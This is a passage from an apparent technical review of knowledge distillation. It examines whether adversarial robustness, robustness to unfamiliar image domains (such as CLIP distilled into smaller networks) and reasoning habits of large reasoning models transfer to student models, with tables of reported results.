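Recent methods also vary which nearby images the teacher gives guidance on. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) pair each image that is hard for the student with a nearby one on which the teacher's loss is no higher than on the original. They report consistent gains over strong baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

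### Matching input gradients

Another approach is to tell the student how the teacher responds around an image without searching for attacks. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, added a term to the ordinary distillation loss:

λ · ‖∇ₓ H[ y, student(x) ] − ∇ₓ H[ y, teacher(x) ]‖₂

The method, called KDIGA (knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment), resembles the Jacobian matching that Wu and colleagues tried, but it compares the gradients of the loss instead of the derivatives of every output. If both networks are linear near an input x, matching their outputs and gradients at x makes them match at nearby inputs too.

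Shao and colleagues prove that a KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher if its distillation loss is zero on all the data and both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. Real students meet neither condition exactly. For the general case, they prove an upper bound on the difference between the student's and teacher's losses on an altered image. The bound is the sum of both networks' losses on the original image, the mismatch between their gradients multiplied by the size of the alteration, and each network's departure from linearity.

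The ImageNet experiments included transfers between convolutional networks and vision transformers. The results in the table are for AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, with changes of up to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Teacher and student | Robust accuracy, teacher | Robust accuracy, student without a teacher | Robust accuracy, KDIGA student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 42.5% | 0.4% | 31.9% |
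| ViT-S to ResNet18 | 6.0% | 0.4% | 25.0% |
| DeiT-S to ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 23.7% |
| Robust ResNet50 to pre-trained ViT-S | 42.5% | 6.0% | 32.6% |

The pre-trained transformer kept its ordinary accuracy of about 77.7%, while the ResNet18 trained with the robust ResNet50 lost more than 14 points. Shao and colleagues conclude that robustness can transfer between very different architectures and that students can surpass their teachers.

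The DeiT result suggests that students may not inherit this robustness from their teachers. DeiT had none to pass on at this attack strength, so gradient matching must have made its student robust in some other way, perhaps by smoothing the student's response around each image. The robust ResNet50 produced a ResNet18 student only 8 points better than DeiT's. The attack was also very weak, since 0.003 is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. With changes of up to 0.01, the ResNet50's student had a robust accuracy of 3.9%, compared with 30.0% for its teacher.

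On CIFAR-10, under adversarial changes of up to 8/255, a MobileNetV2 student reached 6.0% accuracy with soft labels, 17.8% with KDIGA, 20.7% with ARD and 27.5% with KDIGA and ARD combined. But all these students were trained with half the weight on the true labels. Goldblum and colleagues' ARD student, trained without true labels but with the same kind of teacher, reached 50.4%.

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, found direct gradient matching ineffective and matched differences in output instead:

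D[ student(x + δ) − student(x − δ), teacher(x + δ) − teacher(x − δ) ]

where D measures how far apart the two differences are. Adversarially trained networks are nearly linear over such short distances, so each difference is roughly the gradient multiplied by 2δ. Adding this term to ARD raised a ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 24.8% to 28.8%, against AutoAttack.

### More robust teachers can produce less robust students

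*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compared teachers using a variant of ARD and a ResNet-18 student. The last column shows how many of the images altered to fool the student were also effective against the teacher, though the teacher might still classify them correctly.

| Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Altered images effective against both |
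|---|---|---|
| 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |
| 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Robustness transferred best when teacher and student shared weaknesses. The two teachers in the lower rows stayed confident on images that the student got wrong, and their students did worse than they would have with adversarial training alone. These students' performance under attack kept improving on training images but got worse on test images. Lee and Chung tested the role of confidence by mixing true labels into a good teacher's outputs, which made its student less stable under attack and more prone to this overfitting.

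Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, traced the problem to training images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly. Under attack, all 60 ResNet-18 models they tested misclassified 5,217 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, compared with 1,559 for a much larger architecture. A large teacher may be confident about these images because it uses features that the student can't represent. Lee and Chung prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that the student then fits the teacher's answers by memorising noise, which an attacker can exploit. A teacher that is uncertain about these images doesn't push the student to memorise noise in this way.

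A further test of the explanation used real images, with up to 20% of the learnable training images replaced by unlearnable ones. The confident teacher's student became steadily less robust as more images were replaced, while the uncertain teacher's student remained stable. Across five distillation methods, students of an uncertain teacher averaged 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.7% for students of a confident one. The choice of method made a smaller difference than this with either teacher.

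## Does a teacher's competence on unfamiliar kinds of data reach the student?

A model that recognises photographs of dogs may fail on an ordinary pencil sketch of one. If its teacher handles sketches well, distillation on photographs could bring the student closer to the teacher in three ways. The student could give the same answers as the teacher more often, right or wrong. It could get more sketches right. Or it could get more sketches right than we would expect from its accuracy on photographs. The third is the strongest evidence that the student inherited the teacher's competence, because a model that improves on photographs usually improves on sketches too.

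### Agreement on altered images

Ojha and colleagues distilled a VGG19 into a ResNet18 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and measured how often the two chose the same class on five kinds of altered image. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of the independent student's disagreements with the teacher that contrastive training (CRD) removed.

| Test images | Independent | Soft labels | Contrastive | Disagreements removed |
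|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 77.2% | 78.4% | 11% |
| Sketches | 33.6% | 37.6% | 40.5% | 10% |
| Stylised images | 21.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% | 12% |
| Cue-conflict images | 22.8% | 29.3% | 30.9% | 11% |
| Silhouettes | 26.3% | 31.3% | 35.0% | 12% |
| Edge drawings | 12.8% | 31.3% | 37.8% | 29% |

The rise on edge drawings stands out but is the least certain result. The paper's text reports it for edges, while its table lists the same figures under silhouettes. The soft-label score has an error bar of 5 points, and feature matching (Hint) lowered agreement on these images to 10.0%.

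Elsewhere, contrastive training removed about the same share of disagreements on altered images as on ordinary ones. This supports Ojha and colleagues' suggestion that agreement on unfamiliar images has more room to rise. In a second pair, Swin-Base and Swin-Tiny, soft labels removed 5% of disagreements on ordinary photographs and 6% to 16% on the altered sets. Neither pair was compared with students of a different teacher, so the students may have become more like good classifiers in general rather than their own teacher in particular.

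### Domains that only the teacher saw

Agreement doesn't show whether the student became more accurate. Ojha and colleagues tested whether it did by hiding domains from the students, as in their experiment with coloured digits, but with more realistic pictures. VLCS combines four collections of photographs with the same five categories. PACS has seven categories, each shown in photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings. For each dataset, the teacher trained on all four domains and the students on only three.

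| Accuracy on | Independent | Soft labels | Features (Hint) | Contrastive (CRD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, hidden from students | 54.3% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 61.7% |
| Other three VLCS domains, average | 57.8% | 58.5% | 58.0% | 57.3% |
| Photographs in PACS, hidden from students | 40.9% | 49.9% | 48.3% | 44.5% |
| Other three PACS domains, average | 60.7% | 63.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

On VLCS, soft labels added 17.5 points in the hidden domain and less than one point in the others, so a general improvement probably doesn't explain the gain. It could explain a little more of the gain on PACS, where the students also improved in the domains they had seen. A control teacher trained on only three domains would show how much of each gain depended on the teacher's training on the fourth.

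### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on many kinds of altered or newly collected images. Among 78 models with standard training, accuracy on the usual test set closely predicted accuracy on the new ones. They fitted a line to these models after converting each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), a step that *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also describes. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

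ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is its accuracy on the usual test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy the line predicts on the new one. Suppose one model scores 80% on photographs and 75% on sketches, and another scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 70% on sketches for the first model and 82% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of 5 points and the second has −6 points. The second model recognises slightly more sketches than the first, but fewer than the line predicts from its accuracy on photographs.

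A model can also lie above the line even when its training has lowered its accuracy on both the standard and the shifted data. On sets of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet50s trained this way scored 8.5 points lower than ordinary ones. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the change in acc₂.

Few methods moved models above the line on several kinds of naturally varied images. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, though a ResNet101 trained on 300 million images still ended slightly below the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of a training set without changing the kinds of image in it leaves effective robustness unchanged.

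### Distilling CLIP on ImageNet

CLIP has much higher effective robustness than earlier models. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained on captioned pictures from the web to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class with the closest text. Its training data included many drawings and artworks, so sketches are familiar to CLIP, though not to a student trained on ImageNet.

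Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, distilled CLIP into smaller networks using only ImageNet photographs and new images made from them. Their method, discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), makes the new images with a VQGAN, a network that encodes an image as entries from a fixed visual codebook and reconstructs it from those entries. They first alter an image adversarially to fool CLIP, then pass it through the VQGAN, which turns the pixel noise into a visibly different picture. They keep the result only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.

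With x as the original image and x̃ as the new one, the student minimises

L = H[y, student(x)] + KL[teacher(x), student(x)] + KL[teacher(x̃), student(x̃)]

with half weight on each of the teacher's terms. The loss doesn't use the true label for x̃, since the alteration may have made it wrong. The attack targets only the teacher, so the experimenters can generate all the images once, before training the student.

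The table compares versions of the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Renditions are artistic or other non-photographic depictions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains unusually difficult photographs.

| Model | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.9% | 87.7% | 61.6% | 64.2% |
| Student without a teacher | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
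| CLIP's soft labels, ordinary images | 78.6% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| DAD images, no soft labels | 80.2% | 51.7% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| DAD, both together | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
| DAD without the attack on CLIP | 80.9% | 49.3% | 34.9% | 24.0% |

CLIP's soft labels on ordinary photographs raised the student's accuracy on renditions by 12 points, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly. The line predicts lower accuracy on renditions when accuracy on ImageNet falls, so the student's effective robustness on renditions must have risen by at least 12 points. However, the student got worse on ImageNet-A.

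The generated images alone helped about as much as the soft labels did, and on renditions the two gains roughly added up. Even the version without soft labels relied partly on CLIP, which guided the attack and filtered the results. When Zhou and colleagues passed images through the VQGAN without attacking CLIP first, most of DAD's advantage disappeared. With the full method, the student closed about half of its gap to CLIP on renditions and sketches, but only 28% of it on ImageNet-A.

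CLIP does less well on artificial distortions, such as blur and noise. Its soft labels alone raised the student's score on a standard measure of error from 54.5 to 61.5 (CLIP scored 60.2). DAD brought the student's error down to 53.2, but a method that attacked the student instead and used no teacher reached 44.7. However, *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion* (2025) reports better resistance to distortions in small CIFAR-100 students that learned from both CLIP and an ordinary teacher.

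### Does the teacher have to be robust?

The transformer results don't show whether any good teacher would have helped. Zhou and colleagues also distilled several teachers into a ResNet34, using ordinary soft labels and ordinary photographs. One teacher was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with AugMix, a method that mixes distorted copies of each picture. Its student scored 72.6% on ImageNet and 37.9% on renditions. The student of CLIP-RN101, a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, scored 72.4% on ImageNet but 45.4% on renditions. It also scored higher on sketches, with 29.8% against 25.6%. Because the two students were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, their differences on renditions and sketches are good evidence that CLIP passed on some of its effective robustness.

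Zhou and colleagues conclude that the teacher's robustness matters most, but the best choice of teacher also depended on the transfer set. CLIP ViT-L/14 is more robust than CLIP-RN101, yet with ordinary photographs its ResNet34 student scored 41.2% on renditions, less than CLIP-RN101's student. With DAD's images, the ViT-L/14 student did better, scoring 46.0% compared with 42.5%. Ordinary photographs evidently failed to transfer some of the stronger teacher's robustness. The gain came with lower accuracy on ImageNet, where the ResNet34 scored 63.6%, compared with 66.5% without a teacher.

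### Classes that the student never saw

A student could also need targets that carry language structure. In the ImageNet experiments, the targets reflected language only in how CLIP divided its probability among 1,000 class names. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) used language more directly in *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability* because they tested the student on images of classes absent from its training, a harder kind of unfamiliar data.

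The experimenters trained a ResNet18 from scratch to produce image features that it could compare with CLIP's text features. It could then classify a picture of a new kind of flower by finding the flower name with the closest text features. They used six datasets, including birds, cars, flowers and food, and held out some classes for testing. The table shows average accuracy without any training on the held-out classes.

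| What the student learned from | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 65.4% | 12.8% |
| Class names, squared distance to CLIP's image features | 67.4% | 15.3% |
| Class names, contrastive matching of image features | 67.3% | 19.8% |
| Contrastive matching of image features alone | 48.6% | 21.5% |
| Class names, contrastive matching, CLIP's text preferences | 68.7% | 21.7% |
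| The same, with richer descriptions and captions | 69.4% | 24.1% |
| Teacher, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 79.1% |

"Text preferences" are CLIP's probabilities over the texts closest to each image. The student had to match them whenever CLIP classified the image correctly.

Contrastive matching, which works much like CRD, helped more than squared distance, although it left the student's features further from CLIP's. On training images of flowers, the student's features were closest to CLIP's features for the same image 30.5% of the time with contrastive matching and 3.0% with squared distance. On unseen flowers, the rate with contrastive matching was only 2.2%.

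Language made a smaller difference. Matching CLIP's text preferences added 1.9 points on unseen classes, and richer texts added another 2.4, mostly from ChatGPT's descriptions of what each class looks like. Contrastive matching alone, which used no text during training, did almost as well on unseen classes as the version with text preferences. The student still needed CLIP's text features at test time to name new classes.

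The best student was 7 points behind CLIP on seen classes and 55 points behind on unseen ones. Li and colleagues point out that CLIP's training data contained many of these "unseen" concepts. The student's small transfer set had no examples of them. A larger student, ViT-B/32, did worse because it overfitted the training images, so lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main problem.

### How much robustness remains in compressed CLIP models

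Recent work gives students far more varied data. In *CLIP-RD*, Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026) distilled a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned pictures into a smaller one, using about 9.4 million other captioned pictures. The student has an image encoder and a text encoder, and the loss makes it preserve similarities between images and texts, including similarities between its own features and the teacher's. None of the models was trained on ImageNet.

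| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 65.5% | 84.7% | 59.6% |
| ViT-B/16 without a teacher | 35.5% | 31.1% | 46.8% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B/16, distilled | 57.2% | 49.4% | 71.8% | 44.8% |
| Gap closed | 58% | 53% | 66% | 58% |

ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. The student closed a similar share of the gap on every test, so compression did not cause a disproportionate loss of the teacher's robustness.

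But that robustness may not have come from the teacher. Even without distillation, the ViT-B/16 scored 46.8% on renditions but only 35.5% on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' ResNet34, trained on ImageNet without a teacher, scored 32.4% on renditions and 66.5% on ImageNet. The undistilled student apparently already had high effective robustness from training on varied captioned data, though the comparison slightly overstates it because ImageNet's test photographs resemble the ResNet34's training data.

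In another experiment by Chung and colleagues, a ResNet-18 student learned from a teacher trained on the 400 million pictures. The student scored 38.6% on ImageNet, higher than the undistilled ViT-B/16, and 46.2% on renditions, about the same as the ViT-B/16. Distillation therefore made this student more accurate without an obvious increase in effective robustness, although the comparison is rough because the architectures differ. A Swin-T student improved from 43.8% to 51.3% on renditions with a teacher that had trained on the same 9.4 million pictures and scored only 46.8% itself. Some of the gain on altered images evidently doesn't require a robust teacher.

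The gap between teacher and student can also widen when the teacher is stronger. *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025) compared CLIP-type teachers on questions about images. The gap grew from 3.7 points with CLIP-ViT-B to 6.64 with CLIP-ViT-L and 8.38 with SigLIP, a related model.

### Unfamiliar text

Language models show a similar loss. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) found that distilled students trailed their teachers by much more on out-of-distribution text than on familiar text. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) found that students were less resistant overall to misleading cues than teachers trained to resist them, and that the gap varied by cue.

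Kannangara and Dutta suggest that students learn accidental patterns in the transfer set, and that standard distillation makes them copy the teacher even where it relies on such patterns too. They had another language model paraphrase each training example, changing features such as sentence length and vocabulary but not the correct answer. They then measured D, the average difference between the teacher's answers to the versions of an example, and multiplied that example's distillation loss by

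w = exp(−D/τ)

before rescaling the weights to average 1 in each training batch. A smaller τ penalises inconsistency more. With τ = 0.5, an example on which the teacher always gives the same answer gets a weight of 1, and one with D = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.37.

Across two model families, this raised average out-of-distribution performance over standard distillation by 4.34 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 14.94 points on answering questions about a passage. The gains reflect the combined effect of the weights and the more varied transfer set. The student also trained on the correct answers to the paraphrases, so some of the improvement may not have come from the teacher.

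## Which reasoning habits pass from large reasoning models to small ones?

A student can also learn from how its teacher works towards an answer. Many recent language models write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they try an approach, check the result and go back if something looks wrong. Each of these habits has a form (how it appears in the text) and a function (how it helps the model reach an answer). For example, a model that writes "wait" and then repeats the same faulty sum has the form of self-checking without the function.

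### How written reasoning becomes training data

A teacher can acquire these habits without seeing examples of them. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the right layout. Training then weighted each attempt by its reward minus the mean reward of all 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right layout, each correct attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. During training, the chains of thought grew much longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in several experiments below, was trained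 similarly, with some written examples added.

To distil such a model, engineers give it problems, collect what it writes, and usually discard any text with a wrong final answer. The student then learns from the remaining texts by sequence distillation, with the loss

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, y is the teacher's text and q is the student's probability. Every token has equal weight, so a "wait" that led to a correction counts no more than one that didn't. The teacher learned to check its work because checking produced correct answers, whereas the student learns to imitate the text of a model that checks its work.

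The student's training data includes mistakes only if the teacher recovered from them. It leaves out the failed attempts that the filter removed, the teacher's probabilities for other continuations, and anything that influenced the answer but isn't in the text. It also leaves out the student's own flawed steps, the problem that on-policy distillation was designed to solve.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

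DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned several smaller models on 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps, and this model serves as the independent student.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
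| Distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Teacher, R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation closed between 43% and 78% of the gap to the teacher, depending on the test. The distilled model could still improve with further training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, lists a project that used reinforcement learning to raise the distilled 32B model's AIME score to 79.7%, almost equal to R1's.

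The gain could come from extra mathematics training, so a control teacher that doesn't write long chains of thought is needed. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared two teachers of equal size, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both solved the same 7,500 training problems, and ten students learned from either QwQ's long solutions or Qwen2.5's short ones. The table shows the Qwen students' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

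| Student's parameters | Long chains of thought | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | +13.7 |

The largest student clearly learned more from long chains of thought than from short solutions. Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from the short solutions. In the Llama family, the advantage also shifted from short solutions to long chains between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the tokens training had made more likely were mostly words such as "wait" and "but". This suggests that the small students had picked up the form of the reasoning but gained little from it.

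The limit also depends on factors other than size. A 1.5-billion-parameter student specialised in mathematics had a much smaller deficit. DeepSeek-AI's 1.5B student, trained on over 100 times as many samples, scored 83.9% on MATH-500. The 3B student scored 45.9% when trained on a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short, which was better than with either kind alone. The test may also have penalised long answers by cutting them off at 16,000 tokens. In another experiment, a 32B student of the same reasoning teacher averaged 15,902 tokens on AIME problems.

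### Backtracking and self-checking

The best evidence about what students learn from a chain of thought comes from an experiment in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version of the set. Some changes affected what individual steps said, while others affected how the steps fitted together but left the final written solution intact.

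| Training data | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

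Training only on solutions with wrong final answers lowered the student's score by just 3.2 points, whereas shuffling the steps lowered it by 10.2 and eliminated the whole gain. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of each step hardly does. The claim about content is slightly overstated, given what happened when they replaced every digit. Solutions with wrong final answers may also consist mostly of sound steps.

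The small differences aren't very reliable either. Removing a fifth of the keywords appeared to do more harm (62.3% accuracy) than removing all of them, while removing half did almost none (65.9%). Differences of three or four points may therefore be noise. Two of the four tests are competitions with only a few dozen problems. But shuffling also lowered accuracy on the test with 500 problems, from 89.2% to 81.8%.

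Students trained on the shuffled solutions picked up the words that signal backtracking but did not learn to backtrack usefully. Over 92% of their answers began with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Their answers were longer than those of the student trained on the undamaged solutions and contained more of these words, but were no more accurate than the original model's. Students trained on steps from other problems would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The words are not necessary for useful backtracking either, since the student trained on solutions without these keywords kept most of the gain in accuracy.

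Counting how often revisions correct errors is a more direct test of their function. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation*, used a language model to identify a student's attempts to revise its reasoning and judge whether each corrected an earlier error with a genuinely different approach. On programming problems, 75.0% of the teacher's revisions succeeded. After standard on-policy distillation, its 8-billion-parameter student peaked at 44.6%. The teacher and student were the same size, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the gap.

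On-policy distillation ought to help here, because it covers the student's own mistakes. But the teacher's probabilities apply one token at a time, to a line of reasoning that may already be hopeless, and they don't provide a complete alternative step. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the teacher rewrite sentences in failed attempts where the student had been very uncertain about the next token. They kept a rewrite only if the teacher went on to solve the problem, and trained the student to prefer the rewrite to the original sentence. Successful revisions then peaked at 70.0%. The contrast between the two sentences evidently mattered, since a 4B student that only imitated the rewrites scored 43.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 64.5% for one that learned the preference.

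A teacher can also make its student check its work less. In some recent methods, the teacher sees the correct answer or other privileged information while it guides the student. *TeachBack* (2026) cites several studies in which this reduced verification and backtracking. A teacher that has the answer has little need to check its work, and a student that imitates it checks less too, even though the student still needs to.

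### Length and knowing when to stop

Students readily learn to write longer answers. The student that Li, Cao and colleagues trained on undamaged solutions wrote an average of 3,972 tokens per answer on MATH-500, up from 684 before training, and four times as many on the harder AIME problems. R1 also writes more on harder problems, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. The student had therefore learned, to some extent, to use extra tokens where they were most likely to help.

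The habit of stopping at the right point passes less reliably from large models to small ones. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one distillation went well and another collapsed. The table shows how the models behaved on AIME problems. The limit on answer length during training was 16,384 tokens in the first pair and 8,192 in the second.

| | Accuracy | Average tokens | Answers cut off at the limit | Severe repetition |
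|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher (1.5B) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Second teacher (4B) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student almost never stopped, although its teacher almost always did. Cui and colleagues traced this to how the teacher scores text. Before training, they ranked the student's answers by how much more probable they were under the teacher than under the student, the quantity that on-policy distillation rewards. The first teacher favoured correct and shorter answers. The second favoured long, repetitive ones, perhaps because the next token of a repeating text is easy to predict, even though it would rarely have written such answers itself. The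 student learned this preference and amplified it.

A student can acquire a habit that its teacher doesn't have because the teacher gives that habit a high score in text the teacher didn't write. Training without the answers that reached the length limit made the collapse milder and raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Fine-tuning the student on written solutions beforehand also helped.

A teacher may also give a wrong answer a higher probability than the student does, or a correct answer a lower probability, and training then pushes the student the wrong way. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*. They discarded the answers on which the teacher's overall preference conflicted with a correctness check, which raised a 4B student's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 40.7% to 45.9%.

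### Format and the warning about imitation

Format passes most easily. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and compared their style with ChatGPT's. They used a second ChatGPT answer to the same question to show how closely a perfect imitator would match the first.

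| | Before imitation | After imitation | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Writes in an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best one's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 13B model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training didn't improve scores on the tests of programming or general knowledge either. The researchers concluded that imitation copies style much more than ability, and that better base models would help more than further imitation data.

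The R1 distillations overturn this warning for mathematics and programming. A student can't solve unseen competition problems by sounding like R1, and programs rather than crowd workers check the answers. However, the base models were also much stronger than before, the teacher's text included its working at length, and the training problems resembled the tests. Training on examples similar to the test had already worked in 2023, when 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples resembling Natural Questions raised the 13B model's score from 20 to 27. The warning still applies to the smallest students trained on long chains of thought and to students trained on shuffled steps.

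### New abilities or better use of old ones

If imitation adds no ability, a distilled student may simply be making better use of what its base model could already do, and some evidence supports this. Li, Cao and colleagues got similar gains when they changed fewer than 5% of the student's parameters. They also found that training on long chains of thought helped about as much as giving the original model 2 to 16 attempts per problem and counting the best one. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from training.

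Cui and colleagues found no AIME problem that a student could solve only after on-policy distillation. They drew 256 answers per problem from each model, then up to 1,024 from the original student on problems where it seemed to be behind, and checked the reasoning by hand. The extra attempts, however, favoured the original student, and both successful teachers had been trained from that same student by reinforcement learning, so these teachers may have had few new abilities to pass on. Gan and colleagues found that on-policy distillation raised the share of problems a 4B student solved at least once from 41.7% to 55.7%. But they allowed only 8 or 32 attempts per problem, and Cui and colleagues also saw gains with so few attempts.

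Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, avoided this difficulty by controlling exactly what each model knew. Their "facts" were random tables that turn two digits into a third, so a model had to memorise them. The student knew 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, ((a∘b)∘c)∘d, where each result feeds into the next step. It couldn't handle trees such as (a∘b)∘(c∘d), which require returning to an earlier result. One teacher had also learned trees, another had learned five more tables, and a third, the control, was an unchanged copy of the student.

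Across four models, students of the tree teacher solved an average of 79.1% of problems with tree shapes that neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students of the control teacher. Students of the other teacher answered only 13.1% of questions about the new tables. On-policy distillation can therefore give a student a new way of organising its reasoning, at least when the student can already do the individual steps.

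The difference between skills and facts depends on the loss. On-policy distillation normally uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), while ordinary soft-label distillation uses KL(teacher ‖ student). Suppose the correct digit is 8, and the student gives 8 a probability of 0.1% and 0 a probability of 99.9%, while the teacher's probabilities are the other way round. With the ordinary loss, the gradient on the logit for 8 is the difference between the two models' probabilities for 8, which is 0.998 in size. With the reverse loss, it is q₈ · [ln(q₈/p₈) − KL], where q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. This is 0.014 in size, about 70 times weaker, because the whole term is multiplied by the student's small probability. The reverse loss therefore gives a student that is confidently wrong about a fact hardly any push towards the right answer.

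When Tang and Yang switched to the ordinary loss, a 4B student's accuracy on the new tables rose from about 11% to 54%, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. For trees, training on the student's own text gave higher accuracy than training on the teacher's in three of four comparisons and made the correct solutions more probable in all four. This is the clearest comparison of the two approaches, and it shows that they work equally well for learning facts but that the student's own text is better for learning to carry out several steps in order.

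The same pattern appeared on real questions with the reverse loss, but the effect on reasoning was smaller. A student's accuracy on recent competition problems rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, about a quarter of the way to its teacher's 43.8%. A student whose teacher was trained on news facts reached 19.4% on the same problems, so some of the gain may be general. That student scored 9.6% on the news questions, slightly below its starting point, although its teacher scored 84.6%.

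### Confidence, and whether the reasoning explains the answer

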